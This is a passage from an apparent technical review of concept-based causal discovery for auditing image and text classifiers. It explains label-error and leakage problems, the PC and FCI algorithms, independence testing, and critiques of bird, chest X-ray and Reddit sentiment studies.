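If an auditor knows the error rate e of a yes-or-no label, they can recover the true counts. In any group of inputs, let n₁ be the number labelled 1 and n₀ the number labelled 0. The expected number that really are 1 is

N₁ = [(1 − e)n₁ − e·n₀] / (1 − 2e).

In the example, 500 inputs have A = 1, and annotators label 370 of them as B = 1 and 130 as B = 0. The formula gives a corrected B = 1 count of (333 − 13)/0.8 = 400. Among the A = 1 inputs with output 1, annotators label 325 as B = 1 and 45 as B = 0, which gives a corrected count of 360. The corrected share of B = 1 inputs with output 1 is therefore 360/400, or 90 per cent, when A = 1. It is also 90 per cent (90/100) when A = 0, so the gap between the two groups disappears.

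This correction works only if e is below one half and does not depend on A or the output. Experts could estimate e by relabelling a random sample. The corrected counts are themselves uncertain, so an ordinary χ² test on them would understate the uncertainty.

For continuous measurements, *Causal Discovery in the Presence of Measurement Error* (2017) points out that if we knew the error variances, we could calculate the error-free covariances and run a standard search on them. The variances are usually unknown, but Blom and colleagues show how to find an upper bound on them. They look for four correlated measurements whose covariances satisfy σ₁₂σ₃₄ = σ₁₃σ₂₄ = σ₁₄σ₂₃, which indicates that a single variable accounts for all the dependence among them. They then calculate how much variance to subtract from one measurement to make the other three independent given it. If that variable's position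 in the graph allows such a value, the measurement's error variance is at most the amount subtracted.

The tests can then return "unknown" as well as "dependent" or "independent". The method allows for hidden common causes, but it assumes linear relationships, normally distributed variables and the stronger version of causal faithfulness. Labels that record only presence or absence are not normally distributed. *Independence Testing-Based Approach to Causal Discovery under Measurement Error* (2022) offers a correction for linear models with non-normal noise and cites a separate method for binary variables.

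These corrections treat errors as random, which is doubtful when the annotator and the network work from the same picture. An annotator may mistake a shadow on a plain wing for a stripe, and the network may misclassify it in the same way. The label will then agree with the output more often than the true pattern does, and pattern will look more important than it is.

Better labels avoid some of these difficulties. In *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), experts label a small part of the data, and a Gaussian process (a statistical model) extends their labels to images that a vision-language model represents similarly. With experts labelling as little as 1 per cent of the data, this method predicted concepts more accurately than methods that relied on vision-language labels alone. It requires access to the vision-language model's internal representations, which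 some providers do not offer.

### Leakage

A predicted concept may carry information about the input that is unrelated to the concept, a problem known as leakage. *Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane, 2025) gives the example of a predictor that learns from Swiss photographs to associate cows with mountains.

Suppose an auditor applies such a predictor to 1,000 photographs in which cows and mountains each appear half the time, independently. It labels every photograph of a cow correctly, but also applies the label "cow" to 30 per cent of the photographs with mountains and no cow. The audited network's output is positive only when mountains are present, so it is positive for 325 of the 575 photographs labelled "cow" (57 per cent) and 175 of the other 425 (41 per cent). If the auditor hasn't recorded mountains, cows will appear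 to be connected with the output. Random errors could not have caused this, because they only weaken a dependence that already exists.

Leakage can also hide a real cause. If a numerical score for wing pattern also encodes tail shape, holding the score fixed holds tail shape fixed too. Tail shape will then make no difference in the test, so the algorithm will delete its arrow.

High accuracy does not rule out leakage. In 2025, Debole and colleagues measured leakage by taking the concepts least correlated with the true label and testing whether their predicted scores predicted that label better than their correct values did. On a scale from 0 to 1, the Shapes3d predictor trained on reference labels had leakage of 0.18, even though it scored a near-perfect 0.99 for ranking images. For faces, leakage was 0.41 with reference labels and 0.99 with labels from LLaVA.

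One remedy is to convert each score to a yes or no, which discards whatever the exact number encoded. This would not have helped with the cows, whose labels were already yes or no. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) instead adds a training penalty that pulls the score towards 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent, whatever else is in the image. The aim is I(S; X | Z) = 0, meaning that once we know the concept Z, the image X gives no further information about the score S. Any remaining error would then be random. The method needs correct concept labels for training, and auditors can use it only on predictors they train themselves.

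### Learning concepts without interventions

Sani and colleagues tried to extract concepts automatically but found no suitable method. Some methods produced edited images instead of labels, and others produced abstract features that people might not recognise.

Fokkema and colleagues offer a partial solution with mathematical guarantees. They begin with causal representation learning, which tries to recover the variables behind a set of images without concept labels. It usually recovers them in an unknown order and on unknown scales, so variable 4 might be wing colour. They then use a labelled sample to match variables to concepts. For each concept, they fit a regression on all the learned variables, with a penalty that pushes the coefficients of irrelevant variables to zero. They choose the one-to-one matching with the largest total coefficients.

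In the linear version, the matching is guaranteed to be correct with high probability if the true coefficients are large enough for the noise level and sample size. For ten concepts, coefficients of 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a 95 per cent guarantee, the formula requires about 2,500 labelled inputs if correlations between different learned variables are below 1/28. If these correlations exceed 1/14 (about 0.07), the guarantee does not hold at any sample size. Colour and pattern in the bird example have a correlation of 0.6, so the guarantee does not cover the kind of data for which an auditor most needs a causal search.

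Fokkema and colleagues report good experimental results even when the learned variables did not separate cleanly. Their version for more general relationships has a guarantee only as the sample grows without limit. Both versions assume that the first step succeeded, which requires that each image determine the variables behind it. Methods for that step also have other requirements, such as images recorded over time.

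### Concepts that exclude or contain one another

Datasets often record a concept with several values as yes-or-no columns, one for each value. Shapes3d, for example, has ten columns for the ten colours an object can have. If the colours are equally common, any two columns have a correlation of −1/9, because a red object cannot also be blue. In 1,000 images, tests at the 0.01 level would connect most of the 45 pairs of colours, although no colour causes another. Any nine of the columns also determine the tenth.

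Leaving out one column, as Salgado and colleagues did, stops the columns from determining one another exactly, but the remaining columns are still correlated. A single variable with ten values solves both problems, but it divides the data in each test into more cells, with fewer samples in each. Labelling errors can hide the problem, because a model that labels each colour separately may label an object both red and blue. The columns then no longer determine one another exactly, but the dependences among them still come from the coding.

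A similar problem arises when one concept is a subtype of another. Every striped wing is patterned, so "patterned" never varies among striped wings. We can learn whether having a pattern affects the output only from unstriped wings, and few of those may be patterned. A single variable with the values plain, striped and otherwise patterned is safer.

Computed text features can overlap less visibly. Robeer and colleagues include the numbers of words and sentences in a comment as well as its reading grade, which is

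0.39 × (words/sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables/words) − 15.59.

For a fixed number of words and sentences, the reading grade depends only on the number of syllables. An arrow from reading grade to the output may therefore just mean that the model responds to long words. Replacing the grade with syllables per word would make the result easier to interpret.

### Merged and binned values

Merging values puts more samples in each cell of an independence test but discards distinctions that the network may use. In the bird study, black and brown wings share one value, which we can call "dark". Suppose that the two colours are equally common, and that a network outputs "blackbird" for 90 per cent of black wings and 10 per cent of brown ones. If 80 per cent of black-winged birds and 20 per cent of brown-winged birds have black tails, then among dark-winged birds the output is "blackbird" for 74 per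 cent of those with black tails and 26 per cent of the others. This gap remains when "dark wings" is held fixed, even though the tail has no effect on the output.

Dividing a continuous variable into intervals leaves a smaller version of the same problem. Robeer and colleagues divided features with fractional values into ten equal-sized intervals so that they could apply a χ² test. They also kept the ten most common forums and grouped the rest as "other". Comments in the same interval still differ in their exact values, and forums in "other" may have little in common, so holding the interval or category fixed does not fully remove the original variable's influence.

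Narrower intervals reduce the remaining differences but leave fewer comments in each cell. Tests for continuous variables don't need intervals, but common versions assume that relationships are linear. An auditor can repeat the search with different cut points, and should be suspicious of any connection that appears only when the intervals are wide.

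## Searching for a graph when some causes are unrecorded

Sani and colleagues learn their graphs with FCI (Fast Causal Inference), an algorithm that allows for hidden common causes. FCI is a constraint-based method, meaning it runs conditional independence tests and looks for the graphs that fit the results. It builds on PC, an older and simpler algorithm that is named after its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, and assumes causal sufficiency.

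### The PC algorithm

Suppose a shop's network predicts whether readers will find a product review helpful, and it responds only to the review's length. An auditor has recorded whether the author wrote on a phone, whether the product was expensive and whether the review is long. Half the reviews come from phones and half are about expensive products, and these two traits are independent. The share of long reviews is as follows.

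| | Expensive product | Cheap product |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | 90% | 60% |
| Phone | 40% | 10% |

The network outputs "helpful" for 90 per cent of long reviews and 10 per cent of short ones.

*Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning* (Colombo and Maathuis, 2012) describes PC in three steps. PC starts with a connection between every pair of variables, six in this example, and deletes as many as it can. It first tests each pair without conditioning on anything. Phone and price are independent, so PC deletes their connection and records the empty set as their *separating set*, the set of variables it conditioned on when it found them independent. Phone and output are dependent, since the output is "helpful" for 30 per cent of phone reviews and 70 per cent of the others, and so are price and output (62 per cent against 38).

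PC then tests the remaining pairs while conditioning on one other variable. Whatever the device or price, the output is "helpful" for 90 per cent of long reviews and 10 per cent of short ones. PC therefore deletes the connections from phone and price to the output, and records length as the separating set for both. It then tries larger conditioning sets until no variable has enough neighbours left to fill one. The three remaining connections join length to phone, price and the output.

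When PC tests a pair of variables, it conditions only on current neighbours of one of them. This avoids many tests, and if causal sufficiency holds, PC can still separate every pair with no arrow between them. This is because two such variables are independent given the direct causes of one of them, and those direct causes are always among its neighbours.

The second step finds colliders. PC looks for triples A – B – C in which no edge joins A and C, and makes B a collider if B is not in the separating set of A and C. Phone and price were independent without conditioning on length, so PC draws phone → length ← price. The data fit this, because 31 per cent of long reviews of expensive products come from phones, against 14 per cent of long reviews of cheap ones. Length is in the separating set of phone and output, so it is not a collider between those two.

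In the last step, PC uses the arrows it has found to orient other connections. An arrow from the output to length would make length a collider between phone and output, which the second step ruled out, so PC draws length → Ŷ. PC also orients a connection when the opposite direction would create a cycle. It leaves a connection undirected if the direction differs between Markov equivalent DAGs. If the test results are all correct and causal sufficiency and causal faithfulness hold, PC finds exactly the arrows that all the equivalent DAGs share.

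### Allowing for hidden common causes

PC can produce absurd results when there is a hidden common cause. Suppose a concept T and the output Ŷ share a hidden cause, T does not affect Ŷ, and another concept C influences T. C and Ŷ are independent, so PC makes T a collider and draws C → T ← Ŷ, which would mean that the prediction changes the content of the picture. PC cannot draw the connection between T and Ŷ any other way, because each of its arrows has to start at one of the two variables it connects.

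FCI produces a partial ancestral graph (PAG), in which each end of a connection has an arrowhead, a tail or a circle. *Causal Reasoning with Ancestral Graphs* (Zhang, 2008) defines these marks in terms of the graphs that imply the same independences among the recorded variables. On the connection between A and B, an arrowhead at B means that B does not cause A in any of these graphs. A tail at B means that B causes A in all of them, and a circle means that B causes A in some but not in others. The possible connections between a concept Z and the model output are:

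| Connection | What it means |
|---|---|
| Z → Ŷ | Z causes the output, directly or through other variables |
| Z ↔ Ŷ | Neither causes the other, and they have a hidden common cause |
| Z o→ Ŷ | The output does not cause Z, but Z may cause the output, share a hidden cause with it, or both |
| Z o–o Ŷ | The data do not determine either end |

A concept with no direct edge to the output may still be a cause of it. In the review example, FCI returns phone o→ length → Ŷ, so writing on a phone may affect the output through length. An auditor who lists only the concepts adjacent to Ŷ would miss this possible cause.

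FCI starts with PC's deletion step and then runs further tests, because with hidden common causes the set that separates two variables may have to include variables that are neighbours of neither. Tetrad's *FCI*, the manual page for the software that Sani and colleagues used, describes how the algorithm finds candidates for such sets by following paths through the graph. FCI then puts a circle at both ends of every remaining edge, marks the colliders and applies up to ten more rules, which resemble PC's but also cover hidden common causes and selection.

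### What the output constraint adds

The output causes none of the concepts, so the output constraint puts an arrowhead at the Ŷ end of every connection to Ŷ. This excludes Z o–o Ŷ but leaves the other three possibilities. The constraint does not determine the mark at the concept's end, which distinguishes a cause of the output from a concept that only shares a hidden cause with it.

In the example of the 1,000 invented bird photographs, colour and output were independent given pattern, so FCI with the output constraint returns colour o–o pattern o→ Ŷ. This graph does not determine whether pattern causes the output. Pattern must cause it if there are no hidden common causes. But habitat could be a hidden common cause if it influences both the birds' wing pattern and the background of the photograph, and the network responds only to the background. The independences would be the same as long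 as pattern influences colour and habitat affects colour only through pattern.

Sani and colleagues describe the constraint in two ways. In the main text, they say that the output does not cause any concept. In an appendix, they say that the output "must be a descendant" of the concepts, which taken literally would make every concept a cause of the output before the search begins. Their results include Z ↔ Ŷ connections, so they must have imposed the weaker version.

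The constraint is a simple case of *tiered* background knowledge, which divides the variables into groups with a known causal order. Andrews, Spirtes and Cooper (2020), in *On the Completeness of Causal Discovery in the Presence of Latent Confounding*, prove that FCI is sound and complete with such knowledge. Given perfect test results, it therefore finds every edge mark that the independences and the tiers together determine. No other algorithm could resolve the remaining circles without more data, more knowledge or stronger assumptions.

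### How a search can identify a definite cause

To replace the circle in Z o→ Ŷ with a tail, the search can use another variable W that meets three conditions:

- W has a connection to Z with an arrowhead at Z.
- W has no connection to Ŷ.
- W and Ŷ are independent given a set of variables that includes Z.

In the review example, W is phone and Z is length. If length and the output shared a hidden cause L, the graph would contain the path phone → length ← L → Ŷ. Length is a collider on that path, so conditioning on it would make phone and the output dependent. Phone and the output are independent given length, so there is no such hidden cause, and length must cause the output.

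W need not cause Z. People with a lot to write may choose a keyboard, in which case a hidden cause influences both device and length. The connection would then be phone ↔ length, which still has an arrowhead at length. The arrowhead can come from a collider, as it did here with price, or from knowledge about the order of events.

Zhang calls an arrow *visible* if a variable like W, or a certain longer chain of colliders, supports it. He proves that a visible arrow rules out a hidden common cause of the two variables. Other arrows in a PAG still represent causation, but at least one graph compatible with the PAG also has a hidden common cause of the two variables, so the size of their association may differ from the size of the effect.

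The same W can also show that Z is not a cause. If W and Z have a connection, the possible results are these.

| W and Ŷ overall | W and Ŷ given Z | Conclusion about Z |
|---|---|---|
| dependent | independent | Z → Ŷ, if the connection from W has an arrowhead at Z |
| independent | dependent | Z ↔ Ŷ, given the output constraint |
| dependent | dependent, whatever else is in the set | usually undecided |

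A "definite" cause is only as reliable as the test that found no dependence in the first row, and that test may have missed a dependence if the sample was small. Errors in the labels of Z instead make a definite cause look only possible, because they leave a false connection between W and the output.

### A simulation with shapes

Sani and colleagues tested FCI on computer-generated images for which they knew the causes. Each image may contain a circle (C), a vertical bar (V), a horizontal bar (H) and a triangle (T), along with random noise. The true label Y makes some shapes more likely. Bernoulli(p) is a variable that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number into a probability.

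- Y ~ Bernoulli(0.4)
- C ~ Bernoulli(0.25)
- V ~ Bernoulli(σ(−1.13 + 2.3Y))
- H ~ Bernoulli(σ(−2.64 + 3.112V + 1.5974Y))
- T ~ Bernoulli(σ(−2 + 1.3C + 2.2H))

The classifier uses a neural network to detect the four shapes, with an accuracy between 97.8 and 100 per cent for each, and a logistic regression to predict Y from the detections. The regression starts from an intercept of −1.83 and adds 1.56 for a horizontal bar, 1.28 for a vertical bar, 0.09 for a circle and 0.07 for a triangle. If the output is 1 whenever the total is above zero (a predicted probability above one half), then it is 1 exactly when both bars are present. The two bars alone give −1.83 + 1.56 + 1.28 = 1.01, and if either is missing, the total is negative whatever the other shapes are. By the equations, this rule should agree with the true label for 78.1 per cent of images, and Sani and colleagues report 77.89 per cent.

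They then ran FCI on C, T, V and Ŷ, leaving H out of the recorded concepts to imitate an auditor who has not thought of it. The graph the search should find depends on how common horizontal bars are.

| True label | Vertical bar | Share of images | P(H = 1) | Images with H, as a share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 45.3% | 0.067 | 3.0% |
| 0 | yes | 14.7% | 0.616 | 9.0% |
| 1 | no | 9.5% | 0.261 | 2.5% |
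| 1 | yes | 30.5% | 0.888 | 27.1% |

Adding up the last column gives P(H = 1) ≈ 0.42. The rows with a vertical bar show that the output is 1 for about 36 per cent of images.

Triangles have no effect on the output, yet the output is 1 for 62 per cent of images with a triangle and 22 per cent of those without. This is because horizontal bars make both triangles and an output of 1 more likely. An auditor who relied on association would therefore pick out triangles as important.

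Circles expose this. Nothing influences C, and C influences only T, so circles are independent of the output. Among images with a triangle, however, the two are dependent. A triangle appears in 12 per cent of images with neither a circle nor a horizontal bar, 55 per cent with only the bar, 33 per cent with only the circle and 82 per cent with both. By Bayes' rule,

P(H = 1 | T = 1, C = 0) = (0.42 × 0.55) / (0.42 × 0.55 + 0.58 × 0.12) ≈ 0.77

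P(H = 1 | T = 1, C = 1) = (0.42 × 0.82) / (0.42 × 0.82 + 0.58 × 0.33) ≈ 0.64.

If an image has a triangle but no circle, a horizontal bar is the more likely reason for the triangle. About 87 per cent of images with a horizontal bar also have a vertical one. Once we know H, C and T give no further information about V. The output is therefore 1 for about 67 per cent of triangle images without a circle and about 55 per cent of those with one.

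With perfect test results, FCI reasons as follows:

1. C is independent of V and of Ŷ, so FCI deletes both connections and records the empty set as the separating set for each.
2. The connections C – T, V – T, V – Ŷ and T – Ŷ survive every test. For example, among images with a vertical bar, triangles appear in 62 per cent of those with output 1 and 17 per cent of those with output 0.
3. C and Ŷ have no connection, and T is not in their separating set, so T is a collider between them. This puts an arrowhead at T on the connection between T and Ŷ. By the same reasoning with V in place of Ŷ, there is an arrowhead at T on the connection between V and T.
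4. The output constraint puts an arrowhead at Ŷ on its connections with T and V.

In the graph that Sani and colleagues report, the connection between triangles and the output now has two arrowheads (T ↔ Ŷ), which means that triangles do not cause the output and that some concept missing from the list influences both. The connection between the vertical bar and the output has an arrowhead only at the output (V o→ Ŷ), so the vertical bar is a possible cause.

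FCI infers that T is a collider because T is not in the set that separates C and Ŷ. It relies on causal faithfulness instead of directly testing whether C and Ŷ are dependent given T.

FCI's correct conclusion about triangles depends on circles being recorded. Without C, the three remaining variables would all be connected to one another, there would be no collider among the concepts, and FCI would return T o→ Ŷ. Circles are unusually helpful because they influence triangles but are unrelated to the true label. A real dataset whose concepts all relate to the label may have no such concept.

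V remains only a possible cause, although it is a real one. The hidden true label influences V directly and the output Ŷ through H, so it is a common cause of both. A new variable that influenced only V would therefore stay dependent on Ŷ given V, and could not provide the pattern that identifies a definite cause. The hidden label also distorts the apparent size of V's effect. The output is 1 for 80 per cent of images with a vertical bar, but if we forced V to 1 in the equations and let H respond, the output would be 1 for 72 per cent of images. If we drew a vertical bar on every finished image, the output would be 1 for only 42 per cent, because the horizontal bars would not change.

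Even if H were recorded, FCI could not determine whether either bar causes the output. It would correctly delete the connection between triangles and the output, since they are independent given H. But it would return V o→ Ŷ and H o→ Ŷ, because no connection would have an arrowhead at either bar.

### Why many searches end in "possible cause"

In the process that Sani and colleagues assume, the true label influences the concepts, both for the shapes and for most classifiers. If the label also affects the output through an unrecorded concept, it is a hidden cause shared by the output and every recorded concept it influences. The pattern for a definite cause then cannot appear, even for concepts that the network uses.

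The pattern is even rarer in dense graphs, because W must have no connection to the output, and few concepts in a dense graph are independent of the output given the others.

Sani and colleagues acknowledge that allowing for hidden common causes everywhere may lead to weak results. They do not count this as a failure of the analysis, since it shows that the chosen concepts and assumptions are not rich enough to identify the causes. This is reasonable, but a list of possible causes may be of little help to an auditor who has to decide whether a lender's model uses a protected attribute. The ↔ connections may be more useful in practice, because they can rule out a concept as a cause and reveal that another concept is missing.

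More background knowledge can turn circles into tails. Suppose a biologist knows that wing colour and wing pattern never cause each other, and are dependent only because the bird's kind influences both. The connection between them is then colour ↔ pattern, which has an arrowhead at pattern. Colour and output are independent given pattern, so the search can now conclude that pattern → Ŷ. The extra assumption has turned pattern from a possible cause into a definite one without any new data, so the conclusion may be wrong if the assumption is wrong.

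The true label could also serve as W if an auditor has it and is willing to assume that it precedes the concepts. If the recorded concepts account for all of the dependence between the label and the output, the concepts connected to both are definite causes. This condition is hard to meet because a good classifier will usually have learned some sign of the label that was not recorded.

### Choosing an independence test

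FCI needs a test that suits the data. Sani and colleagues used the χ² test for the shapes and the real images. It works for yes-or-no labels and for categories, including a model output with nine bird groups, and it does not assume the categories have an order. This matters for the bird data, where wing colour is coded from 0 for "missing" to 4 for "white". A test based on correlation would treat these codes as amounts.

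For continuous variables with a normal distribution, the usual test is Fisher's z-test, which checks whether a partial correlation is zero. *Causal Structure Learning* (2017) also uses versions of PC and FCI based on rank correlations, which compare the order of values instead of their size, so they allow some non-linear relationships.

Testing is harder when the data mix numbers and categories, such as a review's length and its product type. Dividing the numbers into intervals makes the χ² test possible but only partly controls for the original values. Salgado and colleagues instead turned every variable into yes-or-no columns and applied Fisher's z-test. They had to leave out one of each variable's columns because the test needs the inverse of the covariance matrix, which otherwise doesn't exist. Even then, the test controls only for linear effects. For example, if two variables each depend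 on whether two bars appear together, their partial correlation given the bars can be non-zero even though they are conditionally independent given the bars.

Another option is to compare two regressions. The first predicts one variable of the pair from the conditioning set alone, and the second also uses the other variable. If the second does not predict significantly better, the test treats the pair as independent given the conditioning set. The type of regression can match the type of variable, for example logistic regression for a yes-or-no output. The result still depends on whether the regression has the right form.

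### Significance level and size of the conditioning sets

The significance level α is the probability that a test finds a dependence between two variables that are really independent. It is not the probability that a connection in the final graph is wrong, because the search runs many tests and each result affects which tests come next. Colombo and Maathuis treat α as a tuning parameter, and smaller values tend to give graphs with fewer connections. Sani and colleagues set it to 0.005 for the shapes, 0.01 for the X-rays and 0.05 for the birds.

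A connection survives only if every test on it finds a dependence. The bird data has 27 variables, which form 351 pairs. If all the pairs were independent, about 18 would pass the first round at α = 0.05, though later rounds could still remove them. A true connection has to pass the same rounds. If it faced 20 independent tests, each with a 95 per cent chance of detecting it, it would survive only 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰). Real tests on one pair are not independent, so the loss is usually smaller, but each additional test is another chance to remove a true connection.

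Among the shape images with output 0, triangles appear in 17 per cent of those with a vertical bar and 22 per cent of those without. The expected χ² statistic is large enough to detect this gap at α = 0.005 only with about 8,500 images or more. With fewer, a search that conditions on the output may well delete the connection between vertical bars and triangles. The output constraint makes this test unnecessary, because any two concepts that can be separated can be separated without conditioning on the output, which they precede.

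Limiting the size of conditioning sets reduces both the number of tests and the number of cells with few observations. When testing a bird attribute against the output, the algorithm can condition on any of 25 other attributes. Sani and colleagues' limit of four per set reduces the number of possible sets from about 33.6 million to at most 15,276. The X-ray data have only six other findings, so there are at most 64 sets even without a limit. With a limit of four, two variables that become independent only given five or more others will keep a false connection. That connection can also make the algorithm miss a collider, since it looks for colliders only between variables with no connection.

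### The order of the variables and the cost of the search

The order of the variables in the dataset can change the learned graph when the data are real, though it would make no difference if every test result were correct. PC updates its list of neighbours after every deletion, so a mistaken deletion changes which sets it conditions on next, and the variable order determines which mistakes come first. FCI inherits this problem from PC.

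Colombo and Maathuis demonstrated this on measurements of 5,361 genes in 63 yeast samples. They ran PC with 25 random orders of the genes, and each run returned roughly 5,000 connections. About 1,500 appeared in every run and another 1,500 in at least half, but about 2,000 in each graph appeared in half of the runs or fewer. Predictions of gene effects were much better than chance with some orders and no better than chance with others.

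PC-stable is a version of the PC algorithm that keeps the lists of neighbours fixed until it has finished all the tests with conditioning sets of a given size. The connections it finds therefore don't depend on the order of the variables, though *A Review on Algorithms for Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (2016) notes that this requires more tests and more time. The order can still affect the arrows, because a pair may have several separating sets and the algorithm records the first one it finds. Conservative versions check all the separating sets among the neighbours and mark a collider only if the middle variable is in none of them. A majority version marks a collider if the middle variable is in fewer than half of these sets.

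Colombo and Maathuis call order dependence a minor issue for small numbers of variables, so it should matter much less for seven X-ray findings than for thousands of genes. Tetrad offers both the stable search and the conservative treatment of colliders as settings, and using them on a short list of concepts has little downside for an auditor. Neither setting protects against errors due to the sample, so researchers repeat the search on resampled data.

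PC can handle thousands of variables if each has few neighbours. FCI is slower because it runs additional tests, and the candidate sets for those tests can become very large even when the graph has few connections, according to *A Survey on Causal Discovery Methods for I.I.D. and Time Series Data* (2023). A faster variant, RFCI, avoids those sets by conditioning only on neighbours and running a few extra checks before it orients arrows. The survey lists RFCI as assuming causal sufficiency, apparently by mistake, since Colombo and Maathuis describe it as designed for data with hidden variables. For lists of seven or 26 concepts, running time usually depends more on how densely the concepts are connected than on how many there are, because every neighbour that a concept keeps can double the number of sets to test.

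## Results on bird, chest X-ray and text classifiers

The main applications to image classifiers are two studies that Sani and colleagues circulated in 2020 and published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. In each, they trained a network, collected its predictions, and ran FCI on the predictions and the recorded concepts. They repeated the search on bootstrap replicates, datasets drawn at random with replacement from the original. For each concept, they calculated the share of replicates in which FCI drew Z → Ŷ or Z o→ Ŷ. This share, which they call edge stability, counts definite and possible causes together.

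### Bird photographs

The bird photographs come from a public collection of 11,788 images of 200 species. Sani and colleagues combined related species into nine groups, such as gulls, wrens and woodpeckers, and dropped the birds that fitted none of them, which left 5,514 images. They then removed images from the larger groups, leaving 3,538. They trained a standard image network, ResNet18, on 2,489 of these, and it correctly classified 86.57 per cent of the 529 test images.

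Wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape were the most stable possible causes over 50 replicates and 26 attributes. Sani and colleagues conclude that wing colour and tail pattern do not matter much to the network. This is plausible, but the data allow other explanations.

Sixteen of the 26 attributes are colours, and those of the wing, back, nape and upper parts often match. FCI deletes the connection between wing colour and the output if the two look independent given any set of up to four other attributes. They might look independent given back colour and upper-part colour, even if the network responds to wing colour. The researchers had also merged 14 wing colours into four values, whereas wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape kept all their original values. Wing colour was therefore less likely to show a connection.

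The predictions are also very close to the true labels. The replicates appear to come from the whole dataset, including the training images. If the network classified all the training images and 87 per cent of the rest correctly, its output matched the bird's true group in 96 per cent of the photographs. A search on such data comes close to relating the attributes to the bird's kind instead of to the network's behaviour. If the network recognised gulls only by the sea behind them, for example, wing shape would still predict the output, because the bird's kind influences both its wings and its surroundings. FCI could then return wing shape o→ Ŷ.

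One way to check would be to repeat the search with the true label in place of the output. If the same edges appeared, they would be weak evidence about the network itself. Sani and colleagues do not report this comparison. Using only the test images would also help, but would leave just 529 photographs for 26 attributes.

### Chest X-rays

The second network predicts whether a patient has pneumonia. Sani and colleagues took 120 X-rays that a radiologist had marked as showing pneumonia and added 120 controls. They trained the network on 185 of these images and tested it on the other 55, of which it classified 41 correctly (74.55 per cent). With so few test images, its true accuracy could easily be anywhere from about 63 to 86 per cent.

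The concepts are seven findings from the radiologists' reports: an enlarged heart, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), effusion (fluid around the lung), infiltration (dense material in the lung tissue), masses, nodules and pneumothorax (air around the lung). Across 100 replicates, atelectasis, infiltration and effusion were the stable possible causes of the output, with edges that were sometimes → and sometimes o→. Sani and colleagues call this reassuring because all three are clinically relevant to pneumonia.

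The choice of controls undermines that reassurance. The researchers picked the controls at random from images whose reports contained "no findings". The labels come from the same reports, so all seven are zero for every control, which the researchers do not mention. Any image with at least one finding must therefore be a pneumonia image.

To see the effect, suppose that 40 per cent of patients have fluid whether or not they have pneumonia, and that the network responds only to an unrecorded cloudy patch and always predicts correctly. If the controls were a random sample of people without pneumonia, fluid and the output would be independent. With controls chosen for having no findings, the 240 images divide as follows.

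| | Pneumonia images | Controls | Share with output "pneumonia" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid | 48 | 0 | 100% |
| No fluid | 72 | 120 | 37.5% |

The selection alone creates a gap of 62.5 percentage points. Conditioning on another finding, such as infiltration, does not remove it. Every image with infiltration is a pneumonia image, so the output does not vary among those images. Only the images without infiltration are informative for the test, and the gap remains among them. If all the findings are common enough to stay connected to one another and to the output, there is no collider among them, and FCI returns fluid o→ Ŷ. This edge counts towards edge stability, although fluid has no effect on the network.

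The size of the association then depends only on how common a finding is among the pneumonia patients. If k of the 120 pneumonia images show it and the network is always right, the χ² statistic for the finding and the output is

χ² = 240k / (240 − k).

This exceeds the threshold of 6.63 once k reaches seven. Common findings would therefore tend to keep their edges and rare ones to lose them, regardless of what the network responds to. Atelectasis, infiltration and effusion may simply have been the most common findings in the sample, but Sani and colleagues do not give the counts. Resampling cannot reveal the problem, because every replicate draws on the same controls.

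The selection also creates dependence between findings. If two findings each occur in 30 per cent of pneumonia images, independently of each other, the second occurs in 30 per cent of images with the first but 12 per cent of those without it. With 240 images, this difference is large enough for a χ² test to connect the two findings at the 0.01 level.

The three findings may still be real causes of the output. The network was trained on data selected the same way, so it only had to separate abnormal lungs from normal ones, and any visible abnormality would have helped. But the data cannot distinguish this explanation from the previous one. A better design would use controls without pneumonia regardless of their other findings, which would also train the network to distinguish pneumonia from other conditions.

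### Comparison with LIME and SHAP

Sani and colleagues also applied two popular explanation methods to the same networks. LIME fits a simple model around a single image and highlights the patches that count for or against the predicted class. SHAP estimates Shapley values, here for individual pixels. Both highlighted much of the bird's body or large areas of the lung. Neither could separate the shape of a wing from its pattern, as the learned graphs did. The graphs also gave one explanation for the whole dataset instead of one for each image.

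This comparison shows that the graph is more specific, but not that it is more accurate, because nobody knows the true causes of these networks' outputs and Sani and colleagues compared only a few example images by eye. The graph also had an advantage, since FCI used concept labels for every image and the other two methods used only pixels. A closer comparison would calculate Shapley values for the same concepts. LIME has a different advantage. It hides parts of the image and records how the output changes, so its evidence about a patch comes from a crude experiment, while the evidence for an edge from wing pattern is observational.

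### Reddit comments

Robeer and colleagues applied the approach to text and called it Global Causal Analysis. They trained DistilRoBERTa, a small language model, to classify Reddit comments as positive, negative, neutral or ambiguous. It classified 73.1 per cent of the test comments correctly. They ran FCI only on the model's outputs for the 5,027 test comments, so memorised training labels could not affect the graph.

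The 24 concepts fall into three groups. Thirteen relate to the task, including the forum, emojis, counts of words associated with joy or fear, and average ratings of the words for valence (how positive they are), arousal and dominance. Six, including length and reading grade, are used to test whether the model depends on superficial properties of the text. The last five concern fairness and record gendered words and mentions of names or religions. Robeer and colleagues learned a graph for each group and for all 24 concepts together. They did this for the full four-way output and for each sentiment against the rest, which gave 20 graphs.

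In the graph of task concepts and the "positive" output, joy words and valence were causes of the output, and words associated with trust affected it only through joy words. Emojis and dominance shared hidden causes with the output. In the graph of all 24 concepts and the four-way output, the direct causes were arousal, dominance and the number of sentences. Gendered words and names were connected to the forum but not to the output, which an auditor might take as evidence that the model treats men and women alike.

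Robeer and colleagues criticise the bird and X-ray studies for not assessing how well the graphs describe the model, and propose a three-step evaluation. They first measure how well the concepts predict the output. They then check the graph for obvious mistakes, such as an arrow out of the output or a missing connection between the number of words and the number of characters. Finally, they measure how much the graph changes when they resample the data.

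### What the fidelity score measures

For the first step, they train a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict the model's output from the concepts. They score it on held-out comments using F1, which combines precision and recall. The last column of the table, calculated from their class counts, gives the F1 for answering "yes" to every comment.

| Output | All 24 concepts | Task (13) | Text properties (6) | Fairness (5) | Always "yes" |
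|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four classes | 41.95 | 39.04 | 28.48 | 21.33 | – |
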